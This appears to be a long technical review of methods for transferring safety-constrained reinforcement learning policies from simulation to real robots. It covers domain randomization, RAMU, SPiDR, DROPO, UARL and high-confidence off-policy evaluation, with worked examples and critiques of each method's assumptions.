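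For safety, the benchmark deserves the same suspicion as the range it replaces, because it can indirectly set the lowest friction considered in training. Suppose the braking robot's return is its speed, or zero if it fails to stop in time. A benchmark of 3 metres per second excludes every floor with friction below 0.23, and the trained robot drives at 3 metres per second. On a floor with friction 0.1, it then needs 4.6 metres to stop.

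Lanier and colleagues justify leaving infeasible settings out of training in two situations. In the first, engineers know what performance is achievable in the real environment, so they already have information about the target. In the second, they don't care how the policy behaves when the task is impossible. That may be true of a robot looking for a bowl, but a robot that meets an oily floor should stop or turn back, and it can't learn to do so if training excludes such floors.

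### Giving bad simulators more weight

A compromise between the average and the worst case is to use a weighted average that gives worse outcomes more weight. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) does this in a method called RAMU, where the weighted average serves as the *risk measure*.

RAMU collects data in a single training environment and imagines variations of it. For each recorded move from state $s$ to $s'$, it makes several altered versions

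$$\tilde s'=s+(s'-s)(1+x)$$

In the experiments, $x$ is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each component of the state, so each recorded change becomes up to 20% larger or smaller. RAMU makes five versions, estimates the future cost of each and sorts them. With the risk measure used in the experiments, the worst version gets 46% of the weight, and the others get 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. An ordinary average would give each 20%. RAMU treats the rewards the same way.

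Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to limiting the average cost under the worst reweighting of the model distribution $\mu$, within bounds set by the risk measure. This protects the policy if the engineers chose the wrong probabilities within the range. But a model with probability zero still has probability zero after reweighting, so the proof does not cover effects missing from $\mu$.

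The method was tested on five simulated tasks, with the physics changed after training. Each run had 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 100 unsafe steps per run. Rewards and costs in the table are relative to ordinary safe training in one environment.

| Training | Share of policies within the limit, across all tests | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
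| Domain randomization of the parameter that later changed | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization of a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with the risk measure | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Randomizing the wrong parameter was hardly better than no randomization. For RAMU, most of the improvement came from varying the model, and the heavier weighting added six percentage points. Even the two best methods exceeded the limit in nearly a fifth of the tests.

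RAMU did much worse on a real robot. When As and colleagues ran it with its default settings on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, it followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. They suspect training in a single simulator was the reason. RAMU could be combined with domain randomization, but they did not test the combination, so the result is only weak evidence about risk measures themselves.

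### SPiDR: adding disagreement to the cost

As and colleagues developed SPiDR, short for *Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization*, to keep the ordinary training loop while adding protection against the sim-to-real gap. The starting point is their Wasserstein bound, which adds a term for the gap to the average simulated cost. Both parts add up over the steps of a run, so the policy can pay for the distance as it goes. In theory, each step would cost

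$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+K\max_{\xi\in\Xi}D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)$$

where $K=\gamma L_C/(1-\gamma)$ is the factor from that bound. A policy that keeps the total of $\tilde c$ below $d$ in simulation also keeps the total of $c$ below $d$ in reality. Unlike a fixed safety margin, the penalty is high only where the simulators are inaccurate, so the policy can avoid those situations and act freely elsewhere.

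Since $K$ and $D_W$ are unknown without real data, SPiDR instead asks $n$ simulators to predict the next state $s_i$ from the same state and action, and measures how much the predictions differ:

$$\upsilon(s,a)=\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j})$$

The sum runs over the components of the state, such as each joint's angle and speed. Training proceeds as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of simulators from $\mu$, as in ordinary domain randomization, and gives each one a group of $n$ further simulators.
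2. At each step the policy chooses an action, and the main simulator determines what happens.
3. The $n$ others start from the same state, apply the same action and predict the next state.
4. The program records the cost as $c(s,a)+\lambda\,\upsilon(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is a chosen *penalty weight*. It then discards the predictions and continues from the main simulator's state.
5. A standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning updates the policy, with the original limit $d$.

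The safety theorem has a short proof. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the trained policy and $\tilde C$ its total cost including the penalty. If the penalty is at least as large as the true gap term, then

$$C_{p^*}(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[\tilde C_{\hat p_\xi}(\tilde\pi)\big]\;\le\; d$$

The first inequality follows from the bound, and the second holds because training enforced it. The theorem assumes that the gap is finite, that the expected future cost changes smoothly from state to state, that some policy satisfies the penalized limit, and that training finds such a policy. If no policy satisfies that limit, engineers need a better simulator or a method that learns safely on the real system, according to As and colleagues.

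### Trials on a car and a legged robot

As and colleagues compared SPiDR with ordinary domain randomization on two machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting tyres on the floor, and the Go1 had to follow speed and turning commands. On the real machines, policies trained with ordinary randomization exceeded the cost limits, as described earlier, but those trained with SPiDR stayed within them.

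| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as cost | hitting an obstacle, weighted by kinetic energy, or leaving the arena | any joint in the outer quarter of its range |
| Real trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| Real cost of ordinary randomization | 6.2 times SPiDR's | 26.1 times SPiDR's |

SPiDR's caution did little to reduce performance. The car did its task better with SPiDR because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality, and SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. The results cover five separately trained policies per method, according to As and colleagues' project page. Still, a policy that completes ten trials without a fall could have a failure rate as high as 26%. The Go1's safety constraint also applies to joint positions, so even a perfect guarantee would not rule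 out a fall with the joints in their normal range.

Simpler remedies did not work on the car. In simulation, the team widened the randomized range of its throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but policies trained with ordinary domain randomization still exceeded the limit. For the real car, the team added a safety margin by lowering the limit used in training, in one case to zero. The costs fell but stayed too high, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy that satisfied a limit of zero, even in simulation.

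A further study varied the number of simulators in each group from 1 to 128 on three simulated walking and running tasks. A group of one has no disagreement, so it has no penalty. With eight or more simulators, the policies stayed within the limit on all three tasks, and the reward hardly changed. With up to 32, training took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization. Larger groups measure the spread of $\mu$ more precisely, but they do not make that spread a better measure of how far the simulators are from reality.

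### Effects that every simulator lacks

SPiDR's weakness is that its simulators can all share an error. Suppose the braking robot is moving at 4 metres per second and applies its brakes for a tenth of a second. A simulator with friction 0.5 predicts a new speed of 3.51 metres per second, and one with 0.9 predicts 3.12. The predictions differ, so SPiDR adds a penalty. But if the real brakes have a delay of 0.2 seconds, the speed is still 4.00, higher than both predictions.

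Now suppose that the engineers have measured the friction as 0.6 and no longer randomize it. Every simulator predicts 3.41 metres per second, so the disagreement is zero even though the error is 0.59. The penalty is then zero whatever its weight. Measuring the friction has removed the protection against the unmodelled delay.

Random noise can instead inflate the measured disagreement, because identical simulators appear to disagree when they draw different random outcomes. In the team's two-action example with $\eta=0.1$, the disagreement is 0.24 for the unsafe action and 0.25 for the safe one.

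The paper's Appendix C states the conditions under which disagreement does limit the real gap. Let $p_\mu$ be the mixture obtained by picking a simulator at random and then drawing its next state. The central assumption is that, for every state and action,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\mu)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\max_{\xi\in\Xi}\mathrm{KL}(\hat p_\xi\,\|\,p_\mu)\le\varepsilon$$

The KL divergence measures how surprising outcomes from the first distribution would be under the second. It is infinite if something can happen under the first that has probability zero under the second. Two further assumptions are that the set of states is bounded and that the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount. With high probability, the gap then satisfies

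$$\max_{\xi\in\Xi}D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^*)\;\le\; C_1\,\upsilon(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon+e_n$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are positive factors, and $e_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks towards zero as the number of simulators $n$ grows. The term $C_2\,\varepsilon$, which As and colleagues describe as irreducible model mismatch, remains however large $n$ is. An effect missing from every simulator belongs in this term.

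The brake delay violates the first half of the KL assumption. A speed of 4.00 metres per second has zero probability in every simulator, so the divergence is infinite. If the simulators and the real robot all had the same random noise in the speed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, the divergence would be finite but about 17. The theorem would then apply, but $\varepsilon$ would be far too large for what the paper calls a "mild" gap.

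Simulation can check only the second half of the assumption, which compares the simulators with one another. The first half contains $p^*$, so checking it requires recordings of real transitions, at least in the situations the new policy will encounter. According to As and colleagues, engineers choose the randomization range using their knowledge of the real system, and current simulators have been accurate enough for several robots. Those are reasonable grounds for expecting a small $\varepsilon$, but they don't give its value for a new machine. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* proves safe transfer to environments with different safety-related dynamics, again under an assumption it calls mild.

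### Why disagreement may still be a useful warning

On their conference slides, As and colleagues call disagreement "a good heuristic", and their experiments support that description. In one simulated test, they trained the race car in simplified simulators that all left out the forces between tyres and ground and detailed motor behaviour, then tested it in one that included both. Of the methods tested, only SPiDR stayed within the limit.

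A likely reason is that fast, sharp manoeuvres magnify both differences in the randomized parameters and the effect of forces that the simulator omits. When the team measured disagreement for a pole balanced on a moving cart, it was greatest near the upright position, where a small push can send the pole either way, and it generally rose with stronger actions. In a sequence of snapshots of a four-legged robot, the two highest disagreement values coincided with a stumble and a flip.

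The team also checked the penalty in six simulated tasks, where they could measure the true gap. In every task, the total penalty was larger than the amount by which training had underestimated the cost, though only barely for a walking humanoid.

These results make SPiDR a sensible default for engineers who have already decided to use domain randomization. They are weaker evidence that it protects against faults that do not depend on how the robot moves. If a motor occasionally cuts out and no simulator includes this, disagreement between the simulators will not steer training toward movements that tolerate the failure.

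### Choosing the penalty weight

A large weight $\lambda$ can make up for a large $\varepsilon$. If the predictions always differ by some minimum amount, a high enough $\lambda$ makes the penalty exceed the whole right-hand side of the bound. How high it must be depends on $\varepsilon$ and on units, since the disagreement adds up variances of positions, angles and speeds. Halving the spread of all predictions also divides the penalty by four, whereas it would only halve a distance. A weight that works for one robot or range may therefore be wrong for another. The team found 0.6 sufficient for every range they tried in one simulated cart-and-pole task, and used 45 on the real car.

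To choose the weight, As and colleagues first measure the typical disagreement in simulation, then pick a range of weights that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. Finally, they run policies on the real robot, starting with the largest weight and reducing it until the real cost is close to the limit. On the car, they tried weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65. With a weight of 45, the car met the limit and still reached its goal.

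The last step requires the trials that the method was meant to avoid. According to As and colleagues, the very first run is safe if the initial weight is large enough, and later runs only improve performance. This order is certainly better than starting with the least cautious policy. But choosing a large enough weight depends on prior knowledge, such as how accurate the simulator is, and the first run is also the first test of whether that choice was right.

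Without any real runs, engineers could keep the largest weight for which training still finds a useful policy and accept the loss of performance. They would know that the policy avoids situations in which the simulators disagree, but they would still need data from the real system to know whether that is enough.

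## Can recordings from a safe controller show that the randomization was wide enough?

Engineers can collect real data without running the *candidate policy*, the newly trained policy whose safety is in doubt. Many robots already run under a *baseline policy*, a controller that its operators know to be safe, such as a slow hand-tuned program. Engineers can record the robot under this controller and compare the recordings with their simulators, either to set the randomization range before training or to check it afterwards.

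### Fitting the range to recordings

*Offline domain randomization*, the approach behind DROID and DROPO, trains a policy on simulators drawn from a distribution fitted to recordings. In *DROID*, Tsai, Xu and colleagues (2021) used it to teach a robot arm to open a cabinet door. A person guided the arm through the task once by hand. The arm then repeated the movement ten times while sensors in its joints recorded the torques. The team simulated the same movement with different masses, damping and friction, kept the settings whose torques came closest to the recorded ones, and drew the next batch of settings around those. The resulting policy opened the real door much more often than one trained with standard domain randomization.

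This search favours the single best match, so the distribution tends to shrink to a point. In their benchmark, Tiboni and colleagues found that DROID's distribution consistently ended with almost no spread, which means the policy then trains in effectively one simulator.

Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, fit the width of the distribution as well as its centre. For each recorded moment, the program does the following:

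1. It draws many parameter settings from the current distribution $\mu_\phi$ and puts a simulator with each setting into the recorded state $s_t$.
2. It applies the recorded action in all of them and calculates the mean $\bar s_{t+1}$ and the covariance $\Sigma_{t+1}$ of the resulting states.
3. It calculates how probable the recorded next state is under a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.

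It then adjusts the centres and widths in $\phi$ to make the whole recording as probable as possible:

$$\max_\phi \sum_t \log \mathcal N\big(s_{t+1};\ \bar s_{t+1},\ \Sigma_{t+1}+\epsilon I\big)$$

The small number $\epsilon$ allows for sensor noise. If no single simulator reproduces every recorded movement, a wider distribution makes the recording more probable, so an unmodelled effect can show up as extra width.

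Tiboni and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged hopper. Every training simulator had a torso 1 kg too light, and the methods could adjust only the other three masses.

| Body part | True mass | DROPO, centre and standard deviation | DROID, almost no spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second link | 3.93 kg | 4.71 ± 0.67 kg | 4.02 kg |
| Third link | 2.71 kg | 3.18 ± 0.21 kg | 3.59 kg |
| Fourth link | 5.09 kg | 4.39 ± 0.83 kg | 4.85 kg |

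Policies trained on DROPO's distribution did almost as well as a policy trained in the target, while those trained on DROID's did much worse. Yet DROPO's distribution did not include the target's true values. It extends two standard deviations from each centre, so its lowest mass for the third link is 2.77 kg, just above the true mass, and the torso was wrong in every simulator. The policy probably succeeded because the errors in the masses partly cancelled and training across the remaining spread made it tolerant of error. A fitted range can therefore be useful without containing the real values, but the errors may not cancel in movements that differ from the recorded ones.

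The fitted width also depends on $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the method attributes every mismatch to varying parameters, and the range can become far too wide. If $\epsilon$ is very large, the method attributes the mismatch to noise, and the range shrinks to a single point. The team suggests raising $\epsilon$ until the average prediction error stops falling noticeably, which still requires judgement.

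In a hardware test, a robot arm with a hockey stick had to hit a puck so that it stopped at a target. The recordings came from five random hits. DROPO and DROID both clearly beat randomly chosen uniform ranges and did not differ significantly from each other. The arm gets no feedback after choosing its swing, so it cannot correct errors, and training on a spread of parameters helps less than usual.

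### What the statistical guarantees assume

Fickinger and colleagues prove that such a fit finds the real parameters as the amount of recorded data grows. Their proof uses these assumptions:

- **Coverage.** The real system is one of the simulators, with parameters $\xi^*$.
- **Independent data.** The recorded transitions are independent samples from the real system. For the weaker of their two results, it is enough that the recording process is stable over time.
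- **Regularity.** The probability density of the next state has an upper limit and changes continuously with the parameters.
- **Bounded search.** The centres and widths under consideration lie within known limits.
- **Positive probability.** Every recorded transition has at least some fixed minimum probability under every distribution the search considers.
- **Identifiability.** Only a distribution with all its weight on $\xi^*$ reproduces the real behaviour in the situations that the data covers.

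The fitted centre then converges to $\xi^*$ and the fitted width to zero, meaning that large errors become ever less likely. If the log-probability of a transition also changes at a limited rate as the distribution changes, both converge with probability 1.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that a range is wide enough. With unlimited data of the right kind, no width is necessary, and the theorem doesn't specify how much data a particular robot would need. It also assumes coverage, so engineers cannot use it to establish coverage.

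Recordings also cannot identify a parameter that had no effect on the recorded motion. Tiboni and colleagues point out, for example, that recordings cannot reveal the friction of an object that never moves. The braking robot from the earlier examples has a similar problem if its baseline controller drives at 1.5 metres per second and slows down gently, by 1 metre per second every second. Any floor with a friction coefficient above about 0.10 can supply that much braking, so the recordings look the same on a wet floor with friction 0.3 as on a dry one with 0.9. A candidate that drives at 4 metres per second needs at least 0.41 to stop in time, and no amount of this data would show whether the floor provides it.

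Fickinger and colleagues also consider such incomplete data, for which the fit approaches a set of distributions that all explain the recordings equally well. They cannot say how large this set is without further assumptions.

They also analyse a real system that lies outside the simulator family. For a run of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, they prove

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le \mathrm{Gap}_{\text{fitted}}(\pi)+4H^2\Delta$$

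The two gaps are the lost reward, as defined earlier, for the real system and for the fitted one. $\Delta$ is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real next-state distribution and the fitted one. A policy can lose at most 500 in a run of 500 steps, so the bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is below 0.0005. The recordings cannot confirm this, because the maximum includes situations that the baseline never enters. The fitting procedure reduces the average mismatch in recorded situations rather than the largest mismatch anywhere, so it does not minimize $\Delta$.

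### Widening the range until the critics agree

Danesh and colleagues use recordings to decide when to stop widening the range. Their method, *Uncertainty-Aware RL* (UARL), uses several *critics*, networks that predict how much reward a policy will collect after a given action in a given state. UARL measures uncertainty by how much the critics in this *critic ensemble* disagree. SPiDR instead compares simulators' predictions of the next state.

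1. **Record the baseline.** The baseline policy runs in the target environment and produces a set of recordings.
2. **Prepare two kinds of simulator.** The *nominal* simulators use the current range. The *repulsive* ones use a slightly wider range for one parameter, such as mass.
3. **Train the policy and critics.** The critics learn to predict reward accurately on nominal data. An extra term discourages accurate predictions on repulsive data, where the critics should therefore disagree.
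4. **Measure disagreement.** The critics assess the states and actions in the target recordings, and the program calculates the variance of their predictions.
5. **Widen or accept.** If the variance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the repulsive range becomes part of the nominal one, a wider repulsive range takes its place, and training continues. Once the variance falls below $\tau$, the policy passes.

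If the variance never falls below $\tau$, the team advises stopping and reconsidering the randomization or the recordings.

The extra term works through each critic's prediction error. For critic $Q_i$, this is the difference between its prediction and the immediate reward plus its own discounted prediction for the next step:

$$e_i=Q_i(s,a)-\big(r+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a')\big)$$

Training minimizes

$$\mathbb E_{\text{nominal}}\big[e_i^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{repulsive}}\big[\exp(-e_i^2/2\delta^2)\big]$$

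The exponential is largest when the error is zero, so minimizing it pushes the critic away from a consistent prediction. With the team's usual $\delta=0.01$, the exponential drops to about 1% of its maximum once the error reaches 0.03, and the push then almost disappears.

This formula doesn't compare the critics with one another, so the training objective doesn't stop them from all becoming wrong in the same direction and still agreeing. Their different starting weights probably prevent this in most cases. UARL often uses only two critics, including on the real robot. The variance is then $(Q_1-Q_2)^2/4$, so the decision depends only on the difference between two estimates.

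The threshold comes from 100 runs in conditions the policy has already seen. Danesh and colleagues describe it in one place as the 5th percentile of the variances, which would reject almost every familiar run, and elsewhere as a 95% limit, which is presumably what they mean. They recalculate it each time they widen the randomization, so a policy can pass because the critics' estimates are closer together or because the threshold has moved.

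### Tests on a simulated Ant

Most of the experiments use standard simulated robots. In the main one, a four-legged robot called Ant becomes heavier. The training range starts at the normal mass and widens to five and then ten times that mass. At every stage, the estimates from UARL's critics differed little for masses within the range and clearly more for masses outside it. Four other methods that use critic ensembles distinguished masses inside the range from those outside it less reliably. EDAC, one of the four, did this well after the first widening but rarely after the second.

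Danesh and colleagues tested the deployment check by running the policies in the simulated target at each of three stages, whether or not the policies would have passed it. As the randomization range widened, the critics' variance on the target recordings fell and the reward in the target rose. The team concludes that the variance is an effective proxy for performance in the target.

This evidence is limited because widening the range towards the target should both lower the variance and improve the policy. The two would therefore move together even if the variance were a poor guide to how good any particular policy is. A harder test would be to train several policies on the same range and check whether the variance identifies the bad ones. The target also differed in mass, which was the parameter UARL was widening. The experiment shows that the check can detect when a known parameter needs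 a wider range, but it doesn't test whether the check can detect an effect missing from every simulator.

In another experiment, the friction under a simulated running robot jumped from 0.5 to 0.8 mid-run. Disagreement among UARL's critics rose sharply, but disagreement among the critics of three competing methods did not. Because the robot was already running in the changed conditions, this result supports using critic disagreement as an alarm during operation more than as a check before deployment.

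### The trial on ANYmal-D

The team also tried UARL on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. They recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the real machine. The candidate policy was trained in 4,096 parallel simulators, which at first varied the mass added to the robot's body between −1 and +1 kg. This policy walked stably in simulation, but the critics' variance on the recordings exceeded the threshold, so the policy failed the check.

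After the team widened the range to ±3 kg and trained further, all the recordings fell below the updated threshold. The team widened the range of ground friction in the same way. Using the accepted policy, the robot then walked on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo with a 3 kg payload, and completed every 60-second trial without a fall, an overloaded motor or overheating.

This is a zero-shot success, and the final mass range was narrower than the simulator's default of ±5 kg. But it is little evidence of how often the policy would fail, because Danesh and colleagues do not give the number of trials. If they ran one per surface, three runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63%.

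More importantly, the trial did not test whether the refusal was correct. Danesh and colleagues report no run of the ±1 kg policy on the real robot, either in the main text or in the appendix on ANYmal-D. According to the appendix, if the range is badly chosen, a policy trained for too heavy a robot may hold its body too high and tip over, one trained for too light a robot may crouch and strain its joints, and one trained for too much friction may slip. But without a run of the refused policy, nobody knows whether it would have done any of these things or walked as well as the policy that replaced it.

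This check can raise false alarms. Suppose a threshold lets through 95% of familiar runs, and all ten recordings must stay below it. If the runs are independent, a robot that the randomization covers perfectly has only a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of passing.

The cause of the refusal is also unclear. Danesh and colleagues do not say whether the robot carried the payload during the recordings. If it did not, and the simulated robot had the right basic mass, the added mass was zero, which was already within the ±1 kg range. In that case, something else must have raised the variance, and a wider mass range may have lowered it only by exposing the critics to more varied movements. The missing experiment is to run the refused policy on a tethered robot, which should be feasible for a robot of this kind.

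### An upper limit mistaken for a lower one

Danesh and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that the critics will notice a change in dynamics. Their Proposition 4.3 states that if the real parameters $\xi^*$ differ from the simulated $\xi$, the true values of the policy must differ by at least a certain amount:

$$\|Q_{\xi^*}-Q_\xi\|_\infty\ \ge\ \frac{K}{1+\gamma}\,\|\xi^*-\xi\|,\qquad K=\gamma\,(L_R+L_T L_Q)$$

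Here $L_R$, $L_T$ and $L_Q$ are upper limits on how quickly the reward, the transitions and the value can change. Let $g$ be the left-hand side, and let $b$ be the effect of the parameter change on a single step of the value calculation. The proof combines two correct facts:

$$(1+\gamma)\,g\ge b\qquad\text{and}\qquad b\le K\,\|\xi^*-\xi\|$$

It then concludes that $(1+\gamma)\,g\ge K\,\|\xi^*-\xi\|$. This does not follow, because the value gap is only guaranteed to be at least as large as a quantity that may be tiny or zero.

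A parameter that does not affect the transitions is a counterexample. Let $\xi$ be the mass of a door that the robot never touches. Changing it has no effect on the robot, so $g=0$. But with $L_R=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a change of one unit, the proposition requires a gap of at least 0.50. Since $L_R$ is only an upper limit, $L_R=1{,}000$ is equally valid and would require a gap of almost 500.

Even a correct version would not be enough, because a difference in true values need not make the critics disagree. Another equation in the paper shows why. If $Q^*$ is the correct value in the target, and the $N$ critics have mean $\bar Q$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

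$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (Q_i-Q^*)^2=\sigma^2+(\bar Q-Q^*)^2$$

Suppose the correct value is 5. If two critics predict 10 and 30, the variance of their predictions is 100 and their average squared error is 325. If both predict 20, the variance is zero but the average squared error is still 225. The variance is therefore only a lower bound on the average squared error, because it excludes the error the critics share.

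Danesh and colleagues accept part of this in Proposition B.4, where they state that low variance is "necessary but not sufficient" for concluding that the target lies within the training range, unless the randomization fully covers the parameter space. Engineers who already knew that it did would have little need for the check.

The critics predict reward, not the separate cost that counts unsafe events. Their predictions could agree and be correct for a robot that finishes its task quickly but passes dangerously close to a person.

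### What the recordings leave out

A baseline policy is safe partly because it avoids demanding situations. The candidate policy may run faster, lean further or press harder, in which case the recordings contain none of the states the candidate would reach. Both DROPO and UARL have this problem. Giving more weight to recorded actions the candidate would choose helps only if the baseline sometimes took them.

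UARL also discards useful information about the recorded situations, because its critics receive each state and action but not the next state. A change in dynamics therefore affects the critics' variance only if it leads the baseline to unfamiliar states or actions.

Suppose the braking robot has a brake delay of 0.2 seconds that none of the simulators include. Its gentle baseline controller starts braking at 1.5 metres per second, and a tenth of a second later the speed is still 1.5, although the simulators predict 1.4. The critics receive an ordinary speed and an ordinary braking command, then the same pair again, and nothing in these inputs would make their outputs disagree. The baseline still stops within 1.43 metres, so nothing looks dangerous. But the candidate, braking from 4 metres per second, would overshoot its limit on a floor with friction 0.6.

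DROPO compares the predicted next state with the recorded one, so its results could reflect the delay, which no single friction value reproduces. The fit would either widen the friction range or leave an error that only a large $\epsilon$ could account for. Either result would give engineers a reason to look for a missing effect. It would make sense to add this comparison to UARL, since the recordings already contain the necessary data.

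Danesh and colleagues list other limitations of UARL. It widens one parameter at a time, so it may miss combinations, such as a heavy load on a slippery floor. People still choose the parameters and the size of each step. The policy can also be overconfident if the recordings are incomplete or unrepresentative, for example if they come from a dry week and include no rain.

### A reason to refuse

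The check is still useful if engineers use it only to reject policies. The candidate will usually begin in situations that the baseline also encounters. If its critics disagree strongly even there, the training has not prepared them for ordinary operation, which is a good reason to keep the policy in simulation. The check also requires little extra computation or data. The team measured about a 10% increase in training time, and ten recordings were enough to reject a policy on ANYmal-D. Where a failure would injure someone, needless rejections are acceptable unless they prevent every useful policy from passing.

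A pass is much weaker evidence. It means the critics agree about the baseline's states and actions, which could happen because the range covers the robot, because the critics share an error, or because the problem never showed up in the recordings.

Engineers can at least measure how often the check misses a known kind of fault. They can add a brake delay or a sticking joint to one simulator, treat it as the target, record the baseline there, and train the candidate in simulators without the fault. Running the candidate in the faulty simulator would then show whether the check had passed an unsafe policy. The DROPO paper reports a similar test with the hopper's torso. The UARL experiments varied only mass, friction and starting noise, all of which the method could randomize, so they don't show how often it misses unmodelled faults.

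## Can recordings from a safe controller certify one particular policy?

UARL uses a baseline's recordings to judge the randomization range. Engineers can also use such recordings to estimate the candidate's own expected cost in the target environment without running it there. Estimating one policy's performance from data that another policy collected is called *off-policy evaluation*. If the engineers can also calculate a reliable upper bound on that cost, and the bound is below the cost limit, they have evidence that the exact policy they want to deploy meets the limit.

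### Reweighting the baseline's runs

Most of these estimates use *importance weighting*. Suppose a delivery robot can go through a doorway either slowly or fast. Both policies choose at random but with different probabilities, and the team has 1,000 recordings of the baseline.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's probability | 90% | 10% |
| Candidate's probability | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.556 | 5 |
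| Recorded runs | 900 | 100 |
| Collisions in those runs | 9 | 10 |

The weight is the candidate's probability of taking the action divided by the baseline's. The baseline collided in 19 runs, or 1.9%. With the weights, those collisions count as $9\times0.556+10\times5=55$, so the candidate should collide in about 5.5% of its runs. A direct calculation gives the same answer, because half of the candidate's runs would be slow, with a 1% collision rate, and half would be fast, with a 10% rate.

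In a longer task, the ratios for successive actions multiply. With $\pi_b$ for the baseline and $\pi_c$ for the candidate, the weight after step $t$ is

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_c(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

and the candidate's expected cost is an average over the baseline's real runs:

$$C_{p^*}(\pi_c)=\mathbb E_{\pi_b,\,p^*}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\rho_{0:t}\,c_t\Big]$$

This is the *per-decision* form, which multiplies each cost only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions cannot affect that cost.

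The probability of a recorded run under either policy also depends on the real dynamics $p^*$, but those dynamics are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. The estimate therefore needs no simulator and no coverage assumption. If the real brakes respond late, the recorded costs already include the effect.

### Why long tasks are hard

If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the baseline to take each recorded action, the run's weight after 100 steps is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. If it is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00003. The weights average 1 over many runs, so in a long task most runs have weights near zero and a few dominate the result. *Marginalized Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* describes such estimates as often too variable to be useful, especially in long tasks.

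*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calculates a lower bound on a new policy's reward from another policy's runs. It weights each run's reward by multiplying it, for every step, by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action to the old policy's. In one example, a simulated car climbed a hill in 20 steps, with a total reward between 0 and 1. The weighted reward could in principle have reached about $10^{9.4}$, with a ratio of just under 3 at every step. The largest weighted reward in 100,000 runs was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

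Standard formulas for confidence bounds depend on the largest possible weighted reward, even if nobody has observed it. Two of them gave 95% lower bounds of about −5.8 million and −130,000, which are useless for a quantity that cannot be negative. Thomas and colleagues capped each weighted reward at a threshold chosen from a small part of the data, and obtained a bound of 0.154. Capping never raises the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one.

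Capping the weights is dangerous when estimating costs, because safety requires an upper bound and a cap could hide the runs in which the candidate would do the most damage. A team can prevent this by calculating a lower bound on how far the candidate's cost falls below the maximum. This treats any weight removed by the cap as maximum cost, which is safe but may make every candidate look unacceptable.

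Even with the cap, the method can need a lot of data. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) mentions that a tight bound of this kind may take ten million runs. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reduces the requirement by learning a model of the dynamics and repeatedly resampling the data. Its two methods needed far fewer runs, but their confidence levels are only approximate.

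### From an estimate to a safety test

A team can use a lower bound on a policy's reward as a safety test by accepting or rejecting the policy based on that bound. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), use a fifth of the recordings to find a promising policy and the rest to test it. If the bound falls short of a chosen level, the program returns "no solution found". Testing on separate data guards against accepting a policy that scored well in the search only by luck.

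On the hill-climbing task, the exact version of the test could approve an improved policy after 900 runs, or 400 with a more careful search. A version based on resampling needed as few as 50 runs, but its error rate can exceed the stated level. Fewer than 0.6% of trials on this task approved a bad policy, compared with the 5% the team had allowed.

Repeated testing weakens the guarantee, since each test can approve a bad policy with probability up to $\delta$. The paper originally gave $2\delta$ as the upper limit on the total risk over $k$ rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With $\delta=5\%$, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

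These tests treat low reward as the only kind of harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let users define harm separately. They call a learning algorithm *Seldonian* if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(\text{returned policy})\le0\big)\ge1-\delta$$

where $g$ is above zero for a policy with too much of the undesirable behaviour. The algorithm picks a candidate from one part of the data, tests it on the other and may return no solution.

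One application was choosing insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found better policies using one to five months of data. Each recording covered one day and contained far fewer decisions than a robot makes in a minute.

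### Combining recordings with a simulator

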